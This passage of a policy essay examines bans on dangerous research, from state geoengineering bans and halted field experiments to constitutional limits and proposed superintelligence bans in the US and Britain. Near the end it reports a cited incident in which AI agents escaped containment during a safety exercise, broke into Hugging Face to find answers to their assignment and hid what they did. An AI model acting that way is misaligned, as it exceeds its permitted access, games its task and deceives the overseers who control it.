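Commentators disagree about whether these are bans on research. The Federation of American Scientists' *Conspiracy Theories Are Not a Good Reason to Ban Geoengineering Research*, an article from an American policy group, describes all three states as banning research and deployment. Poulin, in *Solar Radiation Modification (SRM) Primer*, classes Florida's law as a ban on implementation. The texts from Tennessee and Florida never mention research. They forbid only releases into the atmosphere, so a scientist in either state may model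 the climate or test particles in a sealed chamber. For an outdoor experiment the answer depends on what the scientist is trying to do:

| Release | Purpose | Under the Tennessee and Florida wording |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A ship's engine emits sulphur dioxide, which brightens the clouds behind it | To move the ship | Outside the ban |
| An experimenter releases the same gas from a balloon | To reflect sunlight | Forbidden |
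| A pilot seeds clouds over a drought-stricken farm | To make rain | Forbidden |
| A university releases a little aerosol to measure how the particles spread | To learn how they behave | Probably outside the ban |
| The same university sprays one small cloud to see whether it brightens | To affect sunlight, and to learn | Probably forbidden |

The last two rows are uncertain because no court appears to have interpreted the wording. A prosecutor could argue that any solar geoengineering study ultimately aims to affect sunlight. A defence lawyer could reply that this release was far too small to do so, and that its purpose was to collect data.

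The first pair shows that the wording has little to do with the quantity released. Near the American coast, ships may burn fuel with up to 0.1% sulphur. A large container ship burning 100 tonnes of this fuel in a day would emit about 200 kilograms of sulphur dioxide, while a small balloon carries one or two kilograms.

The wording fits some of the legislators' worries better than others. Tennessee's preamble mentions a risk to human health and the environment from "broad scale geoengineering". Harm to people's lungs depends on how much of a substance they breathe in, not on why somebody released it, so a limit on quantity would address that risk better. However, other laws already regulate ship exhaust, and a gram of sulphur cools the planet far more in the stratosphere than at sea level. Many supporters of the bans also object to anybody altering the weather without consent. A purpose test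 suits that objection, though it covers a farmer paying for rain as well as a company trying to cool the planet.

Tennessee's preamble also asserts that the federal government, or others acting for it, "may conduct geoengineering experiments" in the state. Some support for these bills comes from people who believe in chemtrails, the false theory that the trails behind aircraft are chemicals sprayed deliberately by the government. About 10% of Americans believe this, according to Hester and Segall. The ban would do little to stop such a programme if it existed. States generally cannot prosecute federal agencies, and if the spraying were secret, a prosecutor would have to prove its "express" purpose without a public statement of it.

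The state's own lawyers also doubt that it could fully enforce the ban against aircraft, which believers in chemtrails fear most. *Enforceability of Prohibition on Weather Modification Activities* (Skrmetti, Rice and Kernodle, 2025), an opinion from the Tennessee attorney general's office, concludes that the state can probably act against cloud seeding from the ground. Federal law may protect emissions from aircraft engines, and a release from a tank on a plane falls somewhere in between.

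Florida has put more effort into enforcement. Since October 2025 its public airports have had to report every month on aircraft carrying equipment that could be used for weather modification, and residents can report suspicious activity online. Hester and Segall find no documented violations. They add that the state had received no applications for a weather-modification licence in 68 years, so there was no activity for the ban to stop.

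### What decided the fate of actual experiments?

Field experiments on solar geoengineering are rare. The Federation of American Scientists cites a tracker by the non-profit SRM360 that lists 14 outdoor experiments between 2008 and 2028, including cancelled and planned ones. Researchers have completed three of them.

In an experiment called SCoPEx, scientists at Harvard planned to release up to about two kilograms of particles, such as chalk dust, from a balloon in the stratosphere and fly back through the plume to measure it. They first wanted to test the balloon over northern Sweden in June 2021 without releasing anything. The Saami Council, which represents indigenous Saami people, objected that nobody had consulted them and that the technology was too dangerous to develop. In March 2021, the Swedish Space Corporation withdrew from the flight, and Harvard's advisory committee recommended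 waiting for public consultation. Harvard ended the project in March 2024 without a flight. The team had private money and broke no law, but public opposition stopped the experiment by leading its launch partner to withdraw.

In April 2024, University of Washington researchers began spraying sea-salt mist from the deck of a retired aircraft carrier in Alameda, California, to see how the particles behaved. The spray was too small to alter the weather. City officials learned of the work late and told the team to stop. In June the council voted unanimously against letting it resume, although the city's consultants had found no measurable health risk. The Federation of American Scientists attributes the vote to the late disclosure rather than to opposition to the idea itself. California had no ban on geoengineering and the project was privately funded, but the council could refuse because it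 controlled the site.

Make Sunsets, a small American company, releases balloons filled partly with sulphur dioxide and sells "cooling credits" to customers who want to offset their emissions. Its founder launched the first two balloons in Mexico in 2022 without asking the government, which announced in January 2023 that it would prohibit such experiments. That announcement led the company to move its launches to the United States. The Environmental Protection Agency demanded information about the company's work in 2025, but Hester and Segall report that the agency has issued no rules on solar geoengineering. Public hostility had less effect on the company because it needed neither a university's approval nor a large launch site.

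Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds risky research, announced £57 million for 21 climate-cooling projects in May 2025. Five included plans for possible outdoor experiments, such as thickening Arctic sea ice and spraying seawater to brighten clouds. ARIA required an environmental assessment and local consultation before any outdoor work, and appointed an independent oversight committee. The British government said it did not support using solar geoengineering. Funding has mattered most here because it made the work possible and came with conditions that no statute imposed.

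Public funding does not guarantee that a geoengineering experiment will go ahead. In 2011, researchers on the British SPICE project planned to pump water up a hose to a balloon one kilometre above Norfolk. They postponed the test after protests and cancelled it in 2012, citing the lack of rules for such experiments and a patent application that raised a conflict of interest. The water was harmless, but opponents were concerned about where the research might lead, which is also why small releases have attracted so much attention.

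### The call for a non-use agreement

Some scholars want governments to rule out solar geoengineering altogether. The political scientist Frank Biermann and colleagues launched the campaign for a Solar Geoengineering Non-Use Agreement in January 2022, and more than 500 academics have signed its open letter. They ask governments to refuse public money for developing the technology, ban outdoor experiments, grant no patents for it, refuse to deploy it if others develop it, and oppose it in international bodies. Supporters say the agreement would not restrict ordinary climate research.

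The campaigners' main argument is political. Cooling the planet would affect everyone, and they see no fair way for nearly 200 countries to agree on a temperature or share out the side effects. They also fear that governments would cut emissions more slowly if they expected a cheaper remedy. If the particles masked a lot of warming and somebody then stopped releasing them, temperatures would rise quickly, which researchers call termination shock.

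Opponents of the proposal say that banning research would leave societies uninformed. More than 100 scientists signed a rival letter in 2023 that supported research without endorsing use. The Federation of American Scientists argues that field experiments could reveal harm to health and crops, and that Americans will need the knowledge if another country goes ahead. Lazard (2026) finds in *Planetary Power* that states and companies increasingly appear to pursue the technology for strategic advantage, which makes it more likely that another country will go ahead. Stardust, an Israeli-American company, raised $60 million in 2025 to develop its own reflective particles.

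A small experiment that releases a few kilograms of particles can show how they clump together or react with ozone, which models represent poorly. But testing how monsoons would respond would require a release large enough to change the climate. A ban on small tests would therefore prevent some useful research, though allowing them would not settle the questions that worry people most.

Recent politics gives some support to the fear about emissions. *Trump ally floats Republican pitch for sun-blocking technologies* (Hiar, 2026) reports that a former Trump adviser recommended research partly because it might give fossil fuels a temporary lifeline. But this is one adviser's argument, not government policy, and people could still make it if scientists stopped experimenting.

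### Bans and permits in 2026

Legislators have proposed far more bans than they have passed. Between 2023 and 27 July 2026, members of 37 state legislatures and of Congress proposed banning solar geoengineering, according to SRM360's *Proposals to ban solar geoengineering in the US* (2026). Hester and Segall count 133 bills in 38 states, but they also include bills on weather modification. The Federation of American Scientists counts 70 bills in 29 states in the 2026 sessions, and one of those bills became law.

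One reason for caution about bans is that five of the states that have considered them run their own cloud seeding programmes: Idaho, North Dakota, Texas, Utah and Wyoming. A ban on releases meant to affect the weather could end a programme that the same legislature pays for. Another reason is the expense of monitoring a state's airspace, which Wyoming's analysts estimated at about $500,000 a year for their state.

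The main federal statute, the Weather Modification Reporting Act of 1972, requires people who modify the weather to report to the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), but it doesn't let the government forbid the activity. Hester and Segall cite congressional auditors, who found in February 2026 that 78% of the initial reports contained at least one error and that the forms were not designed for solar geoengineering.

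U.S. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene introduced the Clear Skies Act in 2025 to make weather modification and geoengineering a crime, but it did not pass. At a House hearing she chaired, Greene asked "who would control the dial" if scientists could reliably alter the climate, Eos reported. The political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. told the hearing that such questions were a reason for more research and better oversight. *How a conspiracy-fueled campaign could turn Republicans against weather modification* (Hiar, 2026) describes a group called The GeoFight that is continuing the campaign against the technology outside Congress through lawsuits, donations and social media.

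Hester and Segall propose permits instead of bans. Their draft law for Texas would require a permit for any release into the stratosphere that exceeds a set quantity or a set effect on sunlight, and would leave smaller releases and indoor work unregulated. This replaces most of the argument about purpose with a measurement, though regulators would have to set the thresholds. The draft also bars releases with material effects in another state unless that state agrees. Winds carry stratospheric particles around the world, so in practice Texas could license larger experiments but almost certainly not an attempt to cool the planet.

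The Kenai Peninsula Borough, a local government in Alaska, adopted a simpler permit on 20 October 2026, after a company called Rainmaker surprised residents and officials that summer by testing cloud seeding near the town of Homer. Anyone planning weather modification in the borough must now apply first, stating the type and quantity of chemicals and the frequency and duration of flights, according to *Kenai Peninsula Borough Assembly enacts weather modification permit process* (O'Hara, 2026).

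Segall's *Climate Permitting Works* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) calls the Kenai permit law the first of its kind in the world. Western states have long required permits for cloud seeding, and Florida had licences until 2025, but Kenai's law also covers experiments meant to affect the global climate. Segall concedes that other places may want a more explicit standard for deciding applications. Without one, researchers can't tell in advance what the borough would refuse, and officials who dislike the work could ban it in practice by refusing every permit.

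## When is it right, and lawful, to forbid research?

A ban on research is easiest to justify when a mistake would be irreversible and regulators can tell the dangerous work from the rest. Few fields meet both conditions. Constitutions also limit research bans. In Europe and the United States, a government can usually forbid a dangerous experiment if the law clearly defines it, but American courts hardly ever let the government stop a scientist from publishing the result.

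### The argument for a ban

The best argument for forbidding a line of research because it is dangerous has four premises:

1. The work is itself dangerous, or it could produce something that nobody could recall or contain.
2. There would be little time between success and harm.
3. Regulators can recognise the dangerous direction before anyone reaches the end of it.
4. The ban would cost less than the harm it prevents.

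If all four hold, a government that waits for evidence of harm will act too late. The argument doesn't fit human cloning, because many opponents object to the aim itself.

Scientists debated these premises in *Limits of Scientific Inquiry* (1978), a collection that Gerald Holton and Robert Morison edited after the dispute over recombinant DNA. The biologist Robert Sinsheimer wrote that scientists had always trusted nature not to set traps for a curious species, and doubted that they could keep doing so. He would have held back the search for cheaper ways to separate isotopes, for example, because they would make it easier to produce fuel for nuclear bombs. David Baltimore, an organiser of the Asilomar conference, answered that nobody can predict research well enough to stop only the harmful part, and that trying to do so would disrupt science in general.

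### Could anyone take the product back?

People have withdrawn many harmful technologies after years of use. *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (Gans, 2024) gives the example of Thomas Midgley, a chemist responsible for both leaded petrol and the refrigerant freon. Leaded petrol polluted the air with lead and freon damaged the ozone layer, and governments eventually made industry switch to substitutes. The harm was serious, but most of it stopped growing once people stopped using the products.

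That remedy doesn't work for something that copies itself. In 1977 a flu strain almost identical to one from around 1950 appeared in China and the Soviet Union and spread around the world. Many virologists think it came from a laboratory or a vaccine trial, because a virus that had been circulating all that time would have mutated more. Its descendants kept infecting people until 2009. By contrast, when smallpox escaped from a laboratory in Birmingham, England, in 1978, it killed one woman, and health officials contained it by vaccinating and isolating her contacts. Whether the first premise is true therefore depends on the virus.

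Software can be equally hard to recall. Training an AI model produces weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. Once a company publishes them, anyone can keep a copy. A company that keeps the weights to itself can still switch the model off, but supporters of a ban on superintelligence doubt that this would work for a system more capable than its owners.

### How much warning would there be?

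Governments usually regulate a technology after an accident. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), a legal analysis by two supporters of restricting dangerous AI, points out that the United States created its aviation regulator in response to a 1956 collision over the Grand Canyon, the deadliest air accident until then. Regulators can learn from accidents as long as the early ones are survivable. They can also wait to act if success comes only after a long series of failures, as with cloned monkeys, or if the harmful use would be slow and visible. Cooling the planet, for example, would take years of flights that other governments would notice.

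A government that waits for a warning before acting may not get one, as with a virus that spreads before its carriers have symptoms. It may also lose its chance to act. In *Differential Technology Development*, Sandberg cites the Collingridge dilemma, named after the scholar David Collingridge. While a technology is new, it is easy to influence, but the people it will affect have rarely heard of it. By the time they have, companies and customers depend on it.

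### Can regulators recognise the dangerous direction?

Baltimore's objection is hardest to answer for basic research. In the 1960s biologists studied enzymes that bacteria use to cut up the DNA of invading viruses. Within about a decade other scientists were using such enzymes to splice genes, which led to the Asilomar conference. No regulator reading the original grant applications could have foreseen this. Laws are also prone to basic scientific errors. In 2004 voters in Mendocino County, California, approved a ban on growing genetically modified organisms that defined DNA as a "complex protein".

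A ban can start later, though. Forbidding the assembly of a complete mirror bacterium doesn't require anyone to predict which enzyme studies will matter, and the scientists at Asilomar deferred three kinds of experiment that any colleague could recognise. But forbidding only a late step leaves less time to stop somebody determined to take it.

### What does a ban cost?

A ban is worth having if

reduction in the chance of harm × size of the harm > lost benefits + cost of enforcement.

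Suppose that research on a virus has a 1% chance of causing a pandemic that kills ten million people, and that a ban would reduce this risk by a fifth. On average, the ban would save 20,000 lives. If it also prevented a vaccine that would have saved 30,000, the ban would cause more deaths than it prevented. These numbers are invented, and in real cases experts can disagree about the chance of harm by a factor of a hundred or more.

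A ban can sacrifice large benefits even when it fails in its main purpose. Sandberg finds that drug prohibition has drastically reduced scientific research into drugs, while their production and use remain widespread. Researchers are easier to deter than drug dealers because most work openly, in institutions that obey the law and depend on outside funding. Some of the damage can also outlast the restriction. The US government can order inventors to keep a patent secret, and Sandberg reports that such orders reduced later inventions in the same area even after officials lifted them.

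Some of the knowledge lost to a ban would have helped people defend themselves. Experiments that make a bacterium resistant to a drug can show doctors which mutations to test for in patients. Researchers can sometimes get similar information more safely, for example by putting one protein from a dangerous virus into a harmless one. They can then study how antibodies attack the protein, but not how the whole dangerous virus spreads. People therefore lose the least knowledge from a ban when a safer experiment would answer the same question.

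Another objection to bans is that careful researchers obey them and careless ones take over the work. Suppose ten careful laboratories each have a 0.1% chance a year of a disastrous leak, or about 1% in total. A ban closes them, and some of the work moves to laboratories that each have a 0.5% chance. If two of these open, the total risk is about the same as before, and if three open, the ban has made a disaster more likely.

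Inside Telecom's *Banning Superintelligent AI Is a Terrible Idea* reports the technology policy analyst Daniel Castro's objection that an American ban on superintelligence would amount to "unilateral disarmament" while China invests heavily. This is a good objection to a ban by one country if its rivals would carry on, but a weaker one to an agreement among the few countries able to do the work. It also depends on the winner of the race being able to control the result, which supporters of a ban deny.

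A ban might also only postpone the harm. Sandberg discusses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "technology completion conjecture", which holds that people will eventually obtain every important capability unless scientific and technological development stops. Sandberg replies that the order of inventions still matters. If vaccines had existed before long sea voyages, they could have prevented the epidemics that Europeans brought to the Americas. A delay is therefore valuable if people use it to develop protection. Sandberg would rather speed up protective technologies than rely on slowing dangerous ones, because none of the bans he reviews was completely effective. This favours a moratorium paired with funding for vaccines and detectors over a ban with no plan for using the delay.

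Mirror bacteria come closest to satisfying all four premises. They might spread without natural enemies, the final steps in making them are easy to recognise, and scientists can still make individual mirror molecules for drugs. The suspended tuberculosis studies fail the first premise because tuberculosis is treatable and spreads slowly.

### How much do scientists avoid without a ban?

A ban can also lead scientists to give up lawful work because it seems too close to the forbidden kind. *Forbidden Knowledge* (Kempner, Merz and Bosk, 2011) is based on interviews in 2002 and 2003 with 41 researchers at leading American universities, in fields from microbiology to sociology. CBS News reported in 2005 that, in the early results, half of the researchers felt constrained by formal limits, and even more of them felt constrained by unspoken rules.

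The constraint the researchers mentioned most often was the expectation of punishment. They learned what to avoid from stories about colleagues whose careers had suffered. One addiction researcher said that studying whether alcoholics could learn to drink in moderation was ethical, and common abroad, but would be unwise in the United States. A colleague who tried had lost state funding and left the field. *Prosocial motives underlie scientific censorship by scientists* (2023) classes such pressure as "soft" censorship and adds that mentors sometimes apply it to protect a younger colleague.

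Of the 41 researchers, 23 agreed that society has the right to limit what scientists study and how, and 15 disagreed. They were much more willing to accept rules about methods than rules about findings. Thirty-six thought a journal should reject a paper over unethical data collection, but only two thought it should reject one because the results clashed with social norms.

*The Chilling Effect* (Kempner, 2008) examines how scientists responded to a political attack that cost none of them any money. In 2003 a member of Congress tried to cancel five NIH grants, four of them on sexual behaviour, and lost by two votes. A congressional aide then mistakenly sent NIH a lobby group's list of more than 250 other grants. NIH reviewed them all and defended every one. Kempner surveyed the 162 scientists involved, and about half of the 82 who replied had since removed words such as "gay" or "needle-exchange"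 from their applications. One wrote, "I do not study sex workers, I study 'women at risk'". Among those who replied, 17% had dropped studies or chosen not to renew them.

Scientists who had changed their plans may have been more likely to reply, so the true shares could be lower. Still, the survey suggests that a vague ban with real penalties would lead some scientists to abandon harmless work and others to carry on but describe it in terms less informative to a regulator.

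### Can research be wrong without being illegal?

The philosopher Philip Kitcher argues in *Science, Truth, and Democracy* (2001) that scientists may have a duty not to pursue a question, even if the law should not forbid the research. His main example is research into whether some races or one sex are naturally less able. Where prejudice is strong, people accept weak evidence that supports it and ignore good evidence against it, so the research is likely to hurt people who are already disadvantaged, whatever it finds. Kitcher bases freedom of inquiry on everyone's freedom to choose and pursue their own way of life, so he concludes that freedom of inquiry can't justify research that takes this freedom away from others.

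Kitcher nevertheless opposes a legal ban on such research, because people would suspect the authorities of hiding an uncomfortable truth. This reason doesn't apply to dangerous experiments, because a government that forbids people to build a mirror bacterium isn't hiding its belief that one might work. But that ban could draw the attention of someone who wants to cause harm.

### An economic model of research bans

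Gans models two competing technologies, each with at most an even chance of being harmful. People find out whether a technology is harmful only by using it. In each of two periods, scientists choose which technology to work on, and a success raises its quality by one step. Firms then adopt whichever technology suits their industry better. Any harm is at least as large as the benefit of one step but no larger than the benefit of two.

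Suppose each step of progress adds 10 to a technology's value and its harm subtracts 15. After one step the technology is worth minus 5, so nobody should use it, but after two it is worth plus 5. Gans therefore finds that it can be best to put more research into a technology already known to be harmful, because further progress could make it worth using despite the harm.

Gans then compares four policies that a government could adopt once use has revealed a harm:

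| Policy | What happens to the harmful technology | Benefit to society |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Research ban | Scientists stop improving it, but firms may go on using the old version | Lowest |
| Adoption ban | Scientists have no reason to improve it, and nobody uses it | Higher than under a research ban |
| Tax equal to the harm | Firms use it only if scientists improve it enough | At least as high as under an adoption ban |
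| Liability for harm done | As with the tax, but firms also allow for harm that the rival technology might cause | At least as high as under the tax |

Suppose both technologies prove harmful after one step and each has an even chance of a second. With the numbers above, a research ban produces a loss for society, an adoption ban produces neither a gain nor a loss, and a tax or liability produces an expected gain of about 2.

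The ranking depends on assumptions that supporters of research bans would reject in the cases that worry them. In the model, only use causes harm, so laboratories never leak, and firms can abandon a harmful technology whenever they like. Gans also considers each policy by itself, although a government could forbid both research and use. He accepts that the case for prohibition is stronger if the harm is larger than any benefit the technology could bring. He leaves irreversible decisions and international coordination to later work. Liability has a further weakness, because firms in the model never pay more than the technology earns them, and no company could pay for a pandemic. The model is therefore a good argument against banning research into ordinary risky products, but it hardly applies when all four premises hold.

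### How do European and international law protect research?

Germany protects research more explicitly than the United States. Article 5 of its constitution, the Basic Law of 1949, declares science, research and teaching free. Parliament can limit freedom of speech through general laws, but it can restrict research only to protect another constitutional value, such as life, health or human dignity. In 1973 the Federal Constitutional Court defined science as any serious and systematic attempt to find the truth, which is broad enough to include work outside universities.

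Cloning a human embryo has been a crime in Germany since 1991. In 2010 the country's constitutional court upheld strict rules on genetically modified crops, including those grown in field experiments, and accepted that parliament could act before scientists had settled the long-term effects.

Under Article 13 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which became binding in 2009, scientific research "shall be free of constraint". Article 52 permits limits that have a basis in law, serve the public interest or other people's rights, and go no further than necessary. Article 3 prohibits the reproductive cloning of human beings. The Charter binds the EU's institutions, and national governments when they implement EU law.

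The UN's International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights (1966) commits states to respect "the freedom indispensable for scientific research". States may limit this freedom only by law and only to promote the general welfare in a democratic society. The covenant also gives everyone a right to benefit from scientific progress, so a ban that delays a cure affects patients' rights as well as scientists'. In 2020 the committee that monitors the covenant endorsed taking precautions against unacceptable harm even when the science is uncertain. But the committee can't strike down a national law, and the United States has signed the covenant without ratifying it.

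A German or EU court would ask whether a milder rule, such as a licence, could prevent the same harm. This question is close to the fourth premise of the argument for a ban, but the government would have to defend its answer in court.

### Does American law protect experiments?

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects speech, but the Supreme Court has never decided whether this includes doing an experiment. The government has much more freedom to regulate conduct than to suppress ideas. It can forbid people to grow a dangerous virus because the virus might escape. A ban meant to stop people from learning how to make the virus is easier to challenge, because it targets knowledge. A funding ban avoids most of this difficulty, because the government can generally choose which research it pays for.

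A criminal ban also has to be clear. American courts strike down a criminal law if ordinary people can't tell what it forbids, or if it leaves police and prosecutors to decide. Between 1986 and 2000, federal courts struck down bans on fetal experimentation in Louisiana, Illinois, Utah and Arizona under this rule. The plaintiffs in the Arizona case included people with Parkinson's disease who hoped for transplants of fetal tissue. The judges found that doctors could not know where "experimentation" ended and treatment began, since new treatments start as experiments.

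The rule against vague laws also makes a risk test harder to use in criminal law. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down part of a sentencing law that covered crimes with a "serious potential risk" of injury, because judges had to imagine a typical version of each crime and guess how risky it was. The Court did not object in general to laws that apply a standard such as "substantial risk" to what a defendant actually did. A research ban would fall between the two, because a jury would judge a real experiment but would have to estimate what it might have produced.

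### Nuclear secrets and *The Progressive*

Physicists began keeping nuclear research secret before the government required it. In 1940 Leo Szilard and others withheld a measurement showing that graphite would work well in a nuclear reactor. German scientists made a similar measurement, got it wrong and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. Historians disagree about how much this delayed them.

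After the war, the "born secret" rule in the Atomic Energy Act made this secrecy automatic for nuclear fuel production as well as weapons. Officials have rarely enforced the rule against outsiders. Mark and Scher find that prosecutors usually charge leakers under the Espionage Act instead, and that a public trial risks revealing more secrets. In 2001 the government used the Atomic Energy Act to classify SILEX, an Australian company's method of separating uranium isotopes with lasers. This is the only publicly known case of the government using the Act to classify privately developed technology. Sinsheimer had wanted to hold back this type of research.

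Only one court has directly decided whether the government can use the "born secret" rule to stop a publication. In 1979 *The Progressive*, an American magazine, planned to print an article by Howard Morland that explained how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had no access to classified documents and had relied on public sources and interviews. The government asked a federal court in Wisconsin to block the article.

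American courts presume that a prior restraint, an order forbidding publication in advance, is unconstitutional. In 1971 the government tried to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, and lost. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that the government must show that publication would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage". But in *The Progressive*'s case, Judge Robert Warren granted the order because he thought that wrongly refusing it could lead to nuclear war.

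The magazine appealed. In September, before the appeals court decided, a newspaper in Madison printed a letter from another amateur researcher that contained much of the same information. The government dropped the case, and *The Progressive* published the article that November. No higher court has ruled on the question since.

### Bernstein and source code

Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle in the early 1990s. Export controls then required him to get a government licence to publish its source code, the version of a program that people write and read. He sued, and a district judge ruled in 1996 that source code is speech.

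A panel of the federal appeals court agreed in May 1999, by two votes to one. It reasoned that cryptographers use source code to explain ideas to each other, and that the licensing system was a prior restraint because it gave officials too much discretion and applicants too little access to the courts. The judges stressed that not all software is expressive, and they did not decide whether object code, which only a machine can easily read, has the same protection.

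The ruling is not a binding precedent because the appeals court withdrew it to rehear the case with more judges. The government relaxed its export rules before the rehearing. Other courts have since agreed that code can be speech but have often upheld restrictions on what it does. In 2001, for example, a federal appeals court in New York upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs.

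### An experiment, a training run and a paper

Congress could probably forbid a specific dangerous experiment, such as assembling a mirror bacterium. The law would regulate conduct, and a scientist could tell what it covered. A ban on "research that may lead to" a mirror bacterium would be much easier to challenge, because it could include ordinary chemistry.

To train an AI model, engineers run a program that adjusts the model's weights until it performs well. Mark and Scher think that the First Amendment probably protects the training program's algorithms, which engineers write and discuss, but not the weights, which nobody can read as an explanation of anything. They compare weights with object code and cite the Bernstein ruling, though that ruling left the status of object code open. Even if a court treated training as speech, it would probably accept a limit on the amount of computing,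 because the limit would apply regardless of the ideas in the program. A ban on training runs that "aim at" superintelligence would be harder to defend against a vagueness challenge, since developers can disagree about which runs bring it closer.

A licence for training or releasing models would be easier to defend than a complete ban. Mark and Scher expect that if a court considered the licence a restraint on speech, the court would require clear standards, quick decisions, a right to go to court, and proof from the government that a refusal is justified. They also conclude that Congress would have to pass a new law, because no existing agency has clear authority to license AI models or classify AI research, and recent Supreme Court rulings have made judges less willing to read such powers into old statutes.

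An order against publishing a paper would be the hardest restriction to defend. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment protects academic AI research and probably commercial research too, so the government would have to meet Stewart's test by proving that the particular paper made a disaster almost certain. Everyone knew what a hydrogen bomb could do in *The Progressive*'s case, but a paper on a better training method would usually be several steps away from any disaster. The government has a much stronger position with its own employees and contractors, who can agree to keep secrets as a condition of their work.

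## What would the proposed bans on AI research forbid?

No national law bans research towards superintelligence, but campaigners and legislators have drafted several that would. Some define the forbidden work by its aim. Others define it by what the finished AI could do, whether AI is used to build more AI, how much computing is used, or how a discovery affects the field. These definitions differ so much that one could outlaw a model already on sale while another wouldn't cover it at all.

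### By the researcher's aim

In *What could a policy banning AGI look like?* (2024), the AI safety researcher Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, writing as tsvibt, asked how a government could ban research "aimed at creating artifacts that are more capable in general than humanity". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly any intellectual task a person can. Benson-Tilsen did not accept chip export limits or computing cluster inspections as answers, because they slow AI in general. Possible answers were laws against writing an AGI, conspiring to write one, or paying somebody whose job description explicitly mentions making one.

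The rules on conspiracy and job descriptions judge research by its purpose, so they would ban it whether or not it produced anything. Existing models would remain lawful, but their makers might not be able to continue their research. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) point out in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that many AI companies openly aim to surpass humans at all cognitive tasks. A company that trained an identical model only to answer customers' questions would not break these rules.

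Benson-Tilsen thinks it may be manageable to prove what researchers were aiming for, since courts already decide whether a killer intended to kill. But in a murder trial, someone has usually already died. A ban on AGI research would be closer to conspiracy law, under which prosecutors have to prove an agreement and, in many American cases, some act to carry it out. Emails and business plans could supply that evidence until companies learned to write them differently. The rule about job descriptions would be the easiest to check, but also the easiest to evade by changing the wording, as the NIH-funded scientists did when they began to describe sex workers as "women at risk".

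Benson-Tilsen accepts that people could evade such a ban but expects it to slow the work anyway, because researchers like to publish and want others to think well of what they do. The history of human cloning gives this some support, though few people wanted a clone, whereas many companies want more capable AI.

### By what the system could do

In October 2025 tens of thousands of people, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, signed a statement calling for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". A draft bill from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders (2026) quotes the statement's two conditions for lifting the ban: "broad scientific consensus" that developers can proceed safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". The signatories were asking for a moratorium but did not specify who would judge whether scientists had reached a consensus.

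The statement bans development as well as the finished system, but like the Biological Weapons Convention, it does not specify when development starts. If superintelligence means AI better than people at essentially all cognitive tasks, current models fall outside the ban, because they still fail at some things most people can do. It is much less clear whether training their successors does too.

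#### The Sanders-Casar bill

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill on 3 September 2026 with a permanent ban on superintelligence and a temporary pause on advanced AI, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, a release from Sanders's office. In their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar define superintelligence in two ways, and a system has to meet only one of them:

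- It "exhibits or can easily be modified to exhibit" capabilities that match or exceed human ones "across a broad range of domains or tasks".
- It could "plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity", for example by bringing down or weakening the American government.

The human-level definition is surprisingly easy to meet. A system only has to match people at a broad range of tasks, not all of them, and the summary doesn't specify whether it must match an expert or an average person. The leading models of late 2026 do professional-level work in programming, mathematics, translation and many other fields. On a literal reading, they are already superintelligent, and the new federal agency would have to "supervise the destruction" of them.

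The sponsors evidently don't intend that. Casar said that the bill would not pause all AI systems and praised medical breakthroughs, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The separate pause on advanced AI would also be largely redundant if the ban already covered every advanced model. But a company facing dissolution, which the summary calls the "corporate death penalty", would want the definition to match that intention. Individuals could get up to 20 years in prison, which the sponsors compare to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

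The bill also bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Roll Call lists these as the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify the system's own functions. Some current models have at least one of these abilities. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes an incident that the sponsors cited, in which more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise. The agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, to find answers to their assignment, and tried to hide what they were doing.

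A definition by capability has the usual weakness of a result test. Nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it, so a developer might not learn that a model was illegal until it existed. The bill's pause would address this by stopping advanced development, whatever the result, until the agency had written safety rules. Companies would then have to submit plans before development and get approval before releasing a model to the public. The bill therefore combines a permanent ban on a product, a moratorium on research and a licensing system. It would also penalize anyone who "attempts to violate" the ban, so a researcher's aim would matter too.

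#### The British bill

The campaign group ControlAI wrote a bill for Britain with help from Daniel Greenberg, a parliamentary lawyer, according to ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*. The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced it on 8 September 2026. The published draft, ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, defines a superintelligence as an AI system that can seriously damage national security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the government, the armed forces, the intelligence services or the police. The draft never mentions human intelligence. Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* quotes almost the same definition from the version that went to Parliament.

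This definition doesn't always match the ordinary meaning of "superintelligence". It might include a program that could do nothing except shut down police communications across the country, and it would exclude a system that outperformed every mathematician alive but posed no threat to the authorities. Another proposal, ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, likewise defines superintelligence by the harm it could do, as AI that can compromise national security, escape human oversight "and upend international stability".

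A definition based on harm suits the bill's purpose and excludes most existing products. It is debatable whether it covers the strongest hacking models of late 2026. Breaking into a company falls far short of making the police or the army ineffective, but a prosecutor only has to show that the system "can" do serious damage in that way.

The offences extend much further than the definition suggests. It would be a crime to do work designed to develop a superintelligence "or facilitate the development of" one, which is a purpose test. It would also be a crime to act with reckless disregard of a substantial risk of doing so, which is a risk test. A court would presume a substantial risk if the work had in fact materially improved any of four "precursor skills", so the result matters too. Like the American policy on pathogens, the draft combines all three tests. The skills are:

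- breaking into computer systems
- manipulating people into seriously harmful acts
- acquiring financial resources
- developing high-risk technology, such as weapons

In each case the AI must be able to act without meaningful human control.

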